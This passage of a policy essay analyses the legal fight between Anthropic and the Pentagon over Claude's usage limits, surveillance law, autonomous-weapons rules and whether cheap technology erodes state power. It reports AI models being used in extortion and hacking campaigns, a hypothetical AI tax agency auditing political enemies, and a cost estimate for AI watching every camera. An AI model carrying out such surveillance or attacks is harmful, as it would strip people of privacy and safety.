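The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to tell people what it has against them, and listen to their answer, before it takes away something they have a right to. Anthropic had no right to a contract, but Lin held that it had a right to compete for government work like anyone else, and that the government took this right away at the same time as it damaged the company's reputation. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit itself had applied similar reasoning to Hesai, a company that the Department had labelled a "Chinese military company". Lin thought notice would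 have helped Anthropic, since it could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about backdoors.

Katsas and Rao held that the Department had given Anthropic prompt notice and then a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. The 2018 Act lets an agency act first in an urgent case. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Department reconsidered its decision and upheld it in June, although Anthropic complained that it should have heard the result sooner.

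The urgency is hard to see, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the Department for up to six months, and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei on the morning after the designation. A later hearing is also worth less once the official in charge has publicly committed himself, as Hegseth did when he ended his post of 27 February with "This decision is final."

### What remains open

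Both courts accepted that the Department may choose its suppliers. Lin called this undisputed, and Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Department to continue a contract it considered dangerous. Neither court gave Anthropic a right to sell Claude with the restrictions or gave the Department a right to have Claude without them.

Neither court decided whether a company ought to set such terms. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin described the disagreement over Claude's military use as part of "an important public debate". The D.C. Circuit treated balancing a new technology's risks as the Secretary's responsibility, which settles who decides for the Department but not what a company may ask for. Someone can think Anthropic was wrong to refuse and still agree with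 Lin that the government broke the law, or admire the refusal and still accept the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the 2018 Act.

In Washington, Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was still undecided in early December. The company argues that the panel's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A decision to rehear the case would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay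 in force unless the judges also suspended it.

Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the government's appeal of the March injunction. That appeal may no longer matter much, because Lin's August judgment has superseded the injunction. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, a period that would have ended in late October, and no appeal of the August judgment had become public by early December.

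## What "any lawful use" permits

Neither court had to decide how much the law forbids, but the Department's case depends on the answer. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on 26 February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If the law already prohibited both uses, Anthropic's restrictions would not have stopped the Department from doing anything lawful, and an "any lawful use" clause would protect the public just as well. But the law has significant gaps on both subjects. No federal statute bans "mass surveillance" under that name, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department's own policy, which it can rewrite.

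### Data that the government can buy

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give to someone else. It applied this rule, the third-party doctrine, to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers people dial in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

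The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records, nearly 13,000 points, from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that he still had a right to privacy in the record of his movements, and that the police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of it. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow. The Court did not overrule the older cases, question the use of ordinary security cameras or address collection for national security.

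In *Carpenter* the government compelled the phone companies to hand over the records, but it can often buy similar records instead. Data brokers sell people's locations and browsing habits, which they collect from apps and advertising networks. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Department, told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. A 1986 statute stops phone and email companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover most brokers. The Department's intelligence manual treats information that anyone can buy as "publicly available".

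The agencies reasonably argue that nobody forces the broker to sell, and that it would be odd if a shoe company could buy a list that the army could not. But the government, unlike a shoe company, can arrest people, and the seller's consent is not always enough. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that a hotel clerk could not let the police into a guest's room, because the right to refuse belonged to the guest. If people have a similar right in the record of their movements, a broker cannot give up that right for them by selling the record. *Carpenter* did not settle whether selling such records to the government is more like selling them to a shoe company or like letting the police into a guest's room.

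These rules developed when watching people took a lot of labor. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker police had put on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following one car for four weeks took a team of officers, so the police did it only in important cases. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it had let staff search its data on Americans' phones five times in two and a half years. A model could search every phone in the database every night without changing the data's legal status.

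Mass surveillance used to require many people. Boaz Barak of OpenAI writes on Windows on Theory that one per cent of East Germany's population informed for the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. Language models can do much of that work, and can also identify people from data without names. Barak imagines the leaders of an AI-staffed tax agency ordering audits of their political enemies. Each audit might look proper based on the information given to the model carrying it out, which would not include why someone had picked that taxpayer. Choosing people to audit for their politics is illegal, but an outsider would have to see the whole pattern of audits to prove it.

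Courts may extend *Carpenter* to analysis on this scale. A company's planes photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore in daylight for the city's police, and in 2021 a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to retrace people's movements from the pictures. That ruling is good support for Parnell's claim that mass surveillance is illegal. But it concerned ordinary policing, and *Carpenter* did not address national security. A Pentagon lawyer could advise in good faith that the Department may analyse purchased data, and the Department could act on that advice for years before a court reviewed it.

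### Patel's estimate

In March, Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to have a model watch every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens per frame. (Tokens are the units in which models process text and images, and in which providers charge.) He put the price at ten cents per million tokens, for a fairly good open-weight model that can interpret pictures. Each camera produces 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year, so the sum is:

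100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames × 1,000 tokens = 315 million billion tokens

At ten cents per million, that costs $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounded to $30 billion. All the American intelligence agencies together spend a little over $100 billion.

Patel also assumed that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, so ten cents in March would become about 1.8 cents in December. Actual prices depend on the model and on who runs it, so the late-2026 rows below are projections from his assumption.

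| Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures, March 2026 | $31.5 billion |
| Late-2026 price, otherwise the same | $5.6 billion |
| Late-2026 price, 256 tokens per frame | $1.4 billion |
| Late-2026 price, one frame per second | $56 billion |
| Late-2026 price, one million cameras | $56 million |

Patel's inputs are reasonable. The research firm IHS Markit had forecast 85 million American cameras by 2021. A thousand tokens is enough for a fairly detailed picture. Google's Gemma 3 models use only 256 per image, which is enough for a street scene but may blur a distant number plate. Patel left out the cost of the model's answers. If it wrote 50 tokens about each frame, at four times the price per token of reading, the bill would rise by a fifth. But simple software could lower the bill by discarding frames in which nothing has moved, which for most cameras is nearly all of them.

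The estimate covers only the cost of analyzing the images. Most of these cameras belong to shops, offices and homeowners, so the government would first have to get the images, and it would also have to match people from one camera to the next. If the model raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, it would raise 864,000 a day. Officials would need an enormous staff to check them all, or would have to act on some unchecked. But a government that wanted to watch its opponents could use just the million cameras nearest to courthouses, party offices and places where people protest, for a tiny share of the Department's budget.

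Patel's cost estimate also weakens the case for relying on Anthropic's restriction, because it is based on an open-weight model, which no company can take back. Claude might be better at drawing conclusions from material a cheaper model had processed. Withholding Claude could therefore make such a system less capable, though only a law could forbid the system.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. With a semi-autonomous weapon, such as many guided missiles, a person selects the target and the weapon guides itself there.

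The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although a former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it did. CRS (2026), a report by Congress's research service, explains that "human judgment" is broader than control of the weapon. A commander can assess an area, decide to send a weapon there and let it choose its own targets. The directive therefore requires human judgment about when and where to use the weapon, whereas Anthropic wanted a person to decide on each attack.

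However, a Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This may describe the military's practice so far, but it is hard to reconcile with the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon. If it is only a practice, commanders can change it without changing any rule.

The directive's main safeguard is a second review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship from a sudden mass attack are exempt, so the Department's rules already provided for the drone swarm that Michael cited against a flat ban. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's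 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told the Department to review it every year after that. No new text had become public by early December. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so legislators may see a revision before the public does.

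A revision could tighten the rules as well as loosen them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a definition that treats the whole chain of software from sensor to weapon as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military's interest in reliability is a good reason to expect it to reject a drone that might attack its own side. It gives civilians less protection, because a commander may accept a risk to them that he would not accept for his troops.

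Under a plain "any lawful use" clause, the permitted uses change whenever the Department changes its rules. OpenAI tried to prevent this. The contract wording it published cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and the company says use of its models must meet that standard even if the Department later adopts a looser one.

The Department has meanwhile continued to pursue autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress passed no legislation, the secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary".

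### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, an air strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to NOTUS, the military struck the school by mistake, reportedly because out-of-date records listed it as a military facility. Newsweek reported in November that American officials also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir, whose Maven system the military used, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours, but no public evidence shows whether it had any part in choosing this target.

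Amodei has said that a person makes the final decision, and that such a use would not have violated the company's restrictions. He is right about the wording, since neither restriction stopped Claude from helping people find and rank targets. Directive 3000.09 would not have prevented this either, because it covers what a weapon does, not the software that suggests where to aim it.

The case is awkward for Anthropic, which objected to autonomous weapons because Claude might make a grave mistake. A person who approves a long list of targets may not catch such mistakes either. A thousand attacks in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though officers may have longer to review each target because many work at once and planners choose a lot of targets long before a war. Still, a person's approval provides little protection unless he has the time and information to reject the machine's recommendations.

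The law of war requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to check that a target is military. Deliberately attacking a working school would be a war crime, but hitting one by honest mistake usually is not. The military could therefore lawfully use a model to draw up targets and still bomb a school, and an "any lawful use" clause would not forbid this until someone showed that the checks had been inadequate.

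Outdated records contributed to targeting errors long before language models existed. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA put the wrong building on a target list and database checks missed the error because the databases listed the embassy's old address. AI could make such errors rarer by comparing records with recent satellite images, or more common by processing target lists faster than people can check them. Rules that set how recently someone must have verified a target and require a record of why the software suggested it would reduce this danger more than either of Anthropic's restrictions.

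### Who decides what is lawful

When a programme is secret, the executive branch's lawyers usually make the first decision about whether it is legal, and often the final one. For years the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls. From 2006 a secret court approved this by interpreting a statute in a way the public knew nothing about until Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. Two years later an ordinary appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme. Until that ruling, officials could cite the secret court's approval as evidence that they were acting lawfully.

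Courts rarely get to review secret programmes. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some kinds of surveillance, but an agency does not need its permission to buy data. Judges are even more reluctant to review military strikes. After American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued, saying that it had nothing to do with chemical weapons. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case without deciding whether they were right, because it considered the choice of target a matter for the elected branches.

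Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, can see secret files. But the secretary of defense may stop the Defense Department's inspector general from pursuing some sensitive investigations if he informs Congress. Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In February 2025, Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. A new administration may want its own people, but lawyers who have seen their predecessors lose their jobs will find it harder to call a popular plan illegal.

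Congressional committees have the most power, because they can demand briefings and withhold money. The Department must send them a report on lethal autonomous weapons every year until 2029, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* (AGORA) requires it to notify them when it waives the directive's review. But members cannot tell voters what they learn in secret, and officials can be slow to answer. In June Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the rewriting of the directive and asked, among other things, whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to preventing harm to civilians (Gallego 2026). A week later he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing.

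A usage restriction could add an outside check, since the supplier would interpret the words for itself. Anthropic had no way to see how the Department used Claude Gov, but OpenAI's filters might make that check effective, unless Trump's June memorandum prevents it. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they rely on, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If the last phrase applies to the whole list, OpenAI may keep any filter the government has approved. If it applies only to modifications, a filter that blocks a soldier's request may break the rule. Agencies must also end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

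The same memorandum says little about which surveillance is acceptable. It rules out using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which leaves the rules on purchased data unchanged. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum does make commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting those liberties, but it creates no right enforceable in court.

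### Bills on weapons and surveillance

New rules are most likely to come through the annual defence authorisation act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June, and the Republican majority accepted language based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and say more about what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Department would keep a register of failures and near misses. Investigators of a strike like the one in Minab could use these records if the rules covered the software that proposed the target.

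This would not turn Anthropic's weapons restriction into law. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. Its only outright ban would stop AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed also banning AI from nuclear targeting. Senator Mark Kelly, whose own bill supplied parts of the text, wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). People could still have authority over a weapon without deciding on each attack.

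The draft is weaker on surveillance. NOTUS reports that it would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, but the Arms Control Association finds it less specific than the rival Democratic bills. A rule against tracking particular groups would not clearly stop the Department from building a database on everyone. A bill that the House passed in 2024, by 219 votes to 199, would have addressed this problem more directly by requiring intelligence and law enforcement agencies to get a court order for many kinds of data that they now buy. The Senate never voted on it.

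Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by 15 October the full House had passed its version of the defence act, while the Senate's had only got through committee. A week later the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put robust limits in the act. Both chambers must pass the same text by 3 January 2027, or the bill lapses.

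Democrats won both houses in November and take control that day. They wrote most of these proposals, so the next Congress will probably be friendlier to them. The newsletter Transformer said after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Rules in the defence act have a better chance than a separate bill, because a president who vetoes them also holds up the rest of the act. Trump vetoed the act in 2020, and Congress overrode him.

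Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. That is a stronger argument against writing technical details into a statute than against requiring a warrant for purchased data, because the need for a warrant doesn't depend on which models are in use. Congress also passes a defence act every year, so it could revise the weapons rules about as often as Trump has told the Department to review its directive.

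## Whether spreading technology erodes the state's monopoly

The Department's directive and the bills in Congress restrain the armed forces, but not a drug cartel that buys a drone online and fixes a grenade to it. Some writers see private actors like the cartel as the greater threat to the state. They argue that as destructive tools become cheaper, easier to use and harder to trace, more of them can use force that states cannot prevent or punish.

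If they are right, the state is losing its monopoly whatever terms it agrees with its suppliers. The monopoly fails when killers routinely escape punishment, or when people in a town start to obey an armed group instead of the police. A rise in violence alone would not show this, since even a state that is successful in Weber's sense has murders.

### Many hands or a few

Noah Smith fears two futures, either of which would weaken the state. In one, a handful of company heads control superintelligence and governments answer to them. In the other, as he warns in Noahpinion, ordinary people get AI agents more dangerous than a gun or a tank, and eventually someone uses one to kill many people. An obvious remedy for either would make the other worse. Publishing the models' parameters would take power away from the company heads but give the models to everyone, while restricting the best models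 to a few developers would keep them from most would-be killers but make those developers more powerful.

The spread of weapons also has little to do with what the Department wanted in February. Anthropic's two restrictions applied to the government's own use of Claude, so dropping them would not have disarmed anyone. A government worried about private attackers would ask for stronger safeguards on public models. By Anthropic's account, roughly that worry led to the June shutdown of Fable 5.

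### From dynamite to the internet

The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would give individuals a destructive power that had once required large facilities and rare materials. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Lawfare editor Benjamin Wittes and Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum argue that governments that can no longer protect people will lose their legitimacy. They start from the Enlightenment idea that people give up some liberty to a body that can protect them, which makes the rest of their liberty worth having. They argue that computer networks, biotechnology and robotics make this protection harder because they increasingly let anyone attack anyone else from anywhere, creating what they call "many-to-many" threats.

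One example is OxOmar, a hacker who claimed to be Saudi and attacked thousands of Israelis online. It is hard to say whether such a person is a criminal, a terrorist or an enemy fighter, and the Israeli police cannot make arrests in Saudi Arabia.

The conclusion about legitimacy needs more support. Hobbes compared the state with having no state at all, and a state that stops fewer attacks than it used to may still be far better than none. On democratic accounts, legitimacy also depends on how a state makes its decisions, which a hacker does not change.

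Wittes and Blum also see a continuing role for the state. According to American University's *Book Review*, they want governments to have wider surveillance powers, require safety features in dangerous products and set liability standards for software. They point out that Rome built its roads for citizens and soldiers, then had to patrol them because bandits used them too. Their call for surveillance complicates the dispute over Claude, because a government could cite the danger from private attackers to justify the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support.

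In *Power to the people*, Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020), a scholar of terrorism, looks for the same process in the past. She distinguishes closed innovation, in which governments or experts control access to a new technology, as with nuclear weapons, from open innovation, in which anyone can buy it and find new uses for it, as with dynamite. Alfred Nobel meant dynamite for industry, and armies found it too unstable for artillery, but revolutionaries adopted it. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews with a reply from Cronin, describes how Nobel's rivals brought out as many as 125 varieties while governments hesitated to regulate something that mines and railways wanted.

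Dynamite does not fit especially well with the thesis that spreading technology erodes the state's monopoly on force. The historian Richard Bach Jensen estimates that anarchists outside Russia killed about 150 people between 1880 and 1914. Governments responded with explosives laws, bigger police forces and more cooperation across borders, and they ended the period with more control over their populations.

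Cronin's other main case, the Kalashnikov rifle, began as a closed innovation. The Soviet Union kept it secret until 1956, then supplied it to allies and let them make their own. Cronin cites figures showing that rebels won 34.9 per cent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950, and she thinks the rifle was one of the reasons. But European empires were also giving up their colonies then, and friendly governments were sending rebels money and advisers as well as guns. Many of the winners founded states and claimed their own monopoly on force, so the rifle may have helped change who ruled without weakening the state as an institution.

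Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objects that Cronin assumes state power usually manages violence for the better, and overlooks what new technology does for malevolent states. Cronin replies that her book is about other actors and that it describes many government abuses. That is a fair defence of the book's scope, but whether the monopoly is eroding depends on what both states and other actors gain. Cronin herself compares the two, holding that states are also gaining power from technology, but more slowly.

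### Drones

Small drones are the best evidence that spreading technology erodes the state's monopoly on force. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). Many adapt commercial drones. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) counts 565 groups since 2018.

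The number of strikes has grown even faster, from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025. But Security Management's *Global Peacefulness is Deteriorating* (2026) reports that the war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for about four in five strikes since 2018. Ukraine's defence minister said the country's procurement agency had supplied 2.4 million small attack drones in a year, which is more than any cartel could buy.

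ACLED recorded around 670 armed-drone events in Latin America between 2018 and August 2026, more than 72 per cent of them since the start of 2025, according to Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*. Colombia has the steepest rise. UNMAS (2026), the United Nations' mine action service, cites defence ministry figures of 61 effective attacks in 2024 and 333 in 2025. Periódico Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026) reports another 358 between January and November 2026. The counts depend on how an attack is defined. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) notes that ACLED found only 149 attacks in 2025, though ACLED also found a steep rise.

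These attacks have killed far fewer people than drones flown by governments and armies. The Mexican figures below come from Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026), the Colombian deaths from Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'*, and the Sudanese deaths from The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Amaya cites Human Rights Watch for Haiti.

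| Country and period | Who flew the drones | Attacks | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2021–2025 | Cartels and other criminal groups | 221 | 77 |
| Colombia, 2025 | Armed groups | 333 | 20 |
| Haiti, March 2025 to January 2026 | Security forces | 141 operations | At least 1,243 |
| Sudan, 2025 | The army and a rival paramilitary force | Not given | At least 2,670 |

In under 11 months, Haiti's security forces killed about 16 times as many people with drones as Mexico's criminals did in five years. Seventeen of those killed in Haiti were children. Drones account for a tiny share of the killing in Mexico, where more than 100,000 people were murdered over the same five years.

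Drones can also harm people they don't kill, by driving them off their land or frightening them into obedience. A think tank that Amaya quotes believes drones helped to displace more than 54,000 people from one region of Colombia. The Mexican data also give some support to the claim that new weapons are harder to trace, because researchers could not say which group had carried out 136 of the 221 attacks, but most murderers in Mexico escaped punishment long before drones were available.

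The groups with the most dangerous drones usually have help from a government. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups occur in the Middle East and North Africa, where the best-known users include the Houthis, whom Iran arms. According to ACLED, Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply drone technology to Sudan's army, and networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply its enemy, the Rapid Support Forces. Sudan's government has lost its monopoly on force in much of the country, but mainly to the Rapid Support Forces, which it built up itself and which have foreign backing.

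### Printed guns, hired soldiers and hackers

3D-printed guns are spreading from a low base. Police in 20 American cities recovered about 30 of them in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to figures collected by Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group. Anyone who prints a gun avoids the background check and the serial number, which matters most in countries where guns are hard to buy.

Home-made guns often fail, however. A man who attacked a synagogue in the German city of Halle in 2019 carried several, some with printed parts, and they kept jamming. He killed two people and could have killed many more. In Myanmar, rebels printed a small carbine in the first years after the 2021 coup, then largely stopped as they captured and bought military weapons.

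Private military companies depend more on governments willing to pay them than on new technology. After Wagner's mutiny, Russia moved much of the company's African business to the Africa Corps, which the defence ministry controls, and in June 2025 Wagner announced it was leaving Mali. In December 2025 the US Treasury said hundreds of former Colombian soldiers had gone to fight for the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan. Haiti is closer to losing control of its own force. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a company owned by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater, had a ten-year agreement to fight the country's gangs and would later help collect taxes at the border. Haiti's government authorises all this, so it formally keeps its monopoly, but it might struggle to dismiss a company it could not replace.

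Cyberattacks fit the thesis better, because one person can carry them out from another country. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a single criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of more than $500,000. In November 2025 it described a campaign against about 30 targets in which Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company attributed this more ambitious campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state.

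Better tools have not yet made extortion more profitable overall. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid ransomware gangs about $1.25 billion in 2023 and between $800 million and $900 million in each of 2024 and 2025. These estimates do not cover 2026, when much stronger models came out.

### Motive and ability

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that private attacks on a huge scale have been rare because they take both motive and ability, and few people have both. Someone trained to make a weapon of mass destruction usually has a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was an exception. Amodei fears that AI will give such loners an expert's ability.

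Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. In a country of 300 million, suppose that one person in a million wants to commit mass murder on this scale and one in 10,000 has the skill. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be:

300 × 1/10,000 = 0.03

If AI gave the skill to one person in ten, the expected number would be 300 × 1/10, or 30, a thousand times as many, even though nobody has become more violent. Amodei suspects that people with the skill are less likely than others to have the motive, which would make the starting number smaller and the increase larger. The measured effect is much smaller. Anthropic's mid-2025 tests suggested that models might double or triple the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons, though models have improved a great deal since.

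Amodei also discusses what he considers the best objection, that many people who could carry out such an attack would not bother. The work might take months, and most disturbed people are not that patient. A disease is also hard to aim and might kill the attacker. If only one in a hundred of the 30 people in the example persevered, the expected number would fall to 0.3, which is still ten times the original figure. Amodei replies that some terrorists have been very patient, including the hijackers of 11 September 2001, and that one success would be enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely immediately after the means become widely available, but that the risk over a few years is serious.

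Smith thinks this does not go nearly far enough, because Amodei mostly imagines a model that gives a person advice. An agent can also do the work, writing programs and placing orders for days, so an angry teenager would need much less patience. This is a good answer to Amodei's best objection. Smith concludes that AI companies have put weapons into everyone's hands with almost no oversight beyond their own guardrails. He accepts that society also tolerates cars, which can kill a crowd, because the economy depends on them, though drivers need licences and cars have number plates.

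The comparison with weapons suits open-weight models much better than models that run on a company's own machines. A gun maker cannot see where a customer points the gun or take it back, and the maker of an open-weight model cannot watch what people do with it. A company that runs an agent itself can look for suspicious requests, close the account and give its records to the police. Jennifer Spindel, another of Cronin's reviewers, notices the same difference between drones and older weapons. Drones from the Chinese company DJI sent their location to the manufacturer at every launch, whereas Nobel collected no information about who used his dynamite.

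### Murder, terrorism and war

Deaths from private violence have mostly not risen as weapons have spread, which suggests that the spread of weapons is not enough to weaken the state. The Institute for Economics & Peace finds that deaths from terrorism have fallen to their lowest level since 2008, even though hundreds of armed groups have taken up drones. The fall was uneven. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated assaults on army bases in the Sahel, where the jihadist group JNIM has used drones in more than 100 cases in three years.

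Homicide rates have fallen too. The United Nations put the world's homicide rate at 7.4 per 100,000 people in 1993 and 5.8 in 2021. In 35 American cities tracked by the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, homicides fell by 21 per cent in 2025, after police had found more and more 3D-printed guns for several years.

The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that the homicide rate in western Europe fell from more than 20 per 100,000 in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Guns became far cheaper and more accurate over the same period. Police forces and courts also became far more effective, and this change seems to have mattered more than the weapons people could get.

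However, a low murder rate does not prove that the state controls violence. Homicides in the Brazilian state of São Paulo fell by more than two thirds after 1999, and some researchers partly credit a prison gang, the PCC, which punished unauthorised killings in the districts it ran. The gang in effect had its own monopoly on force there. Low average death rates also cannot rule out the single enormous attack that Amodei fears. Terrorism killed few Americans in 2000, but the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning the following year.

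Deaths in war rose from around 29,000 in 2008 to more than 181,000 in 2025, but mainly because of the wars in Ukraine and Sudan. States are also doing more of the fighting. ACLED found government forces directly involved in 74 per cent of violent events in 2025, the highest share since it began covering the whole world. Their share of violence against civilians rose from 20 per cent in 2020 to 35 per cent, although armed groups and mobs still committed most of it.

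These figures suggest that private groups are not overtaking states. They do not show that the states are secure, because a government that people obey seldom needs to attack them. Myanmar's army, for example, accounts for nearly a third of all violence by state forces against their own citizens, and it has lost much of the country to rebels.

### Attack and defence

A tool that helps attackers often helps defenders too, and sometimes helps them more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI and security, argued in 2019 that growing investment by both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. Finding flaws in software is a simple case. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. If they search independently and the defender repairs every flaw it finds in time, the attacker can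 use, on average:

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools help the attacker when both sides' tools are weak, but help the defender once the tools find most flaws. This is a reason to give defenders a model like Mythos before anyone else has one. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and even in the last row there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one remains. Defenders are also slower than the formula assumes. A hospital may take months to install a patch, and some old equipment never gets one.

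Defence against drones depends on having equipment in the right place. Mexico's defence secretary says the army has deployed 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border with good results. But most recorded attacks have been in central Mexico, especially Michoacán and Guerrero, hundreds of kilometres to the south.

In biology, Amodei expects the attacker to keep the advantage because a disease, unlike a vaccine, spreads by itself. He sees more promise in controlling materials. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers' requests, but no federal law requires this, and in one study 36 of 38 companies filled an order that included genetic material from a dangerous virus. He supports mandatory screening to supplement safeguards on AI models.

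### What control of a few developers could achieve

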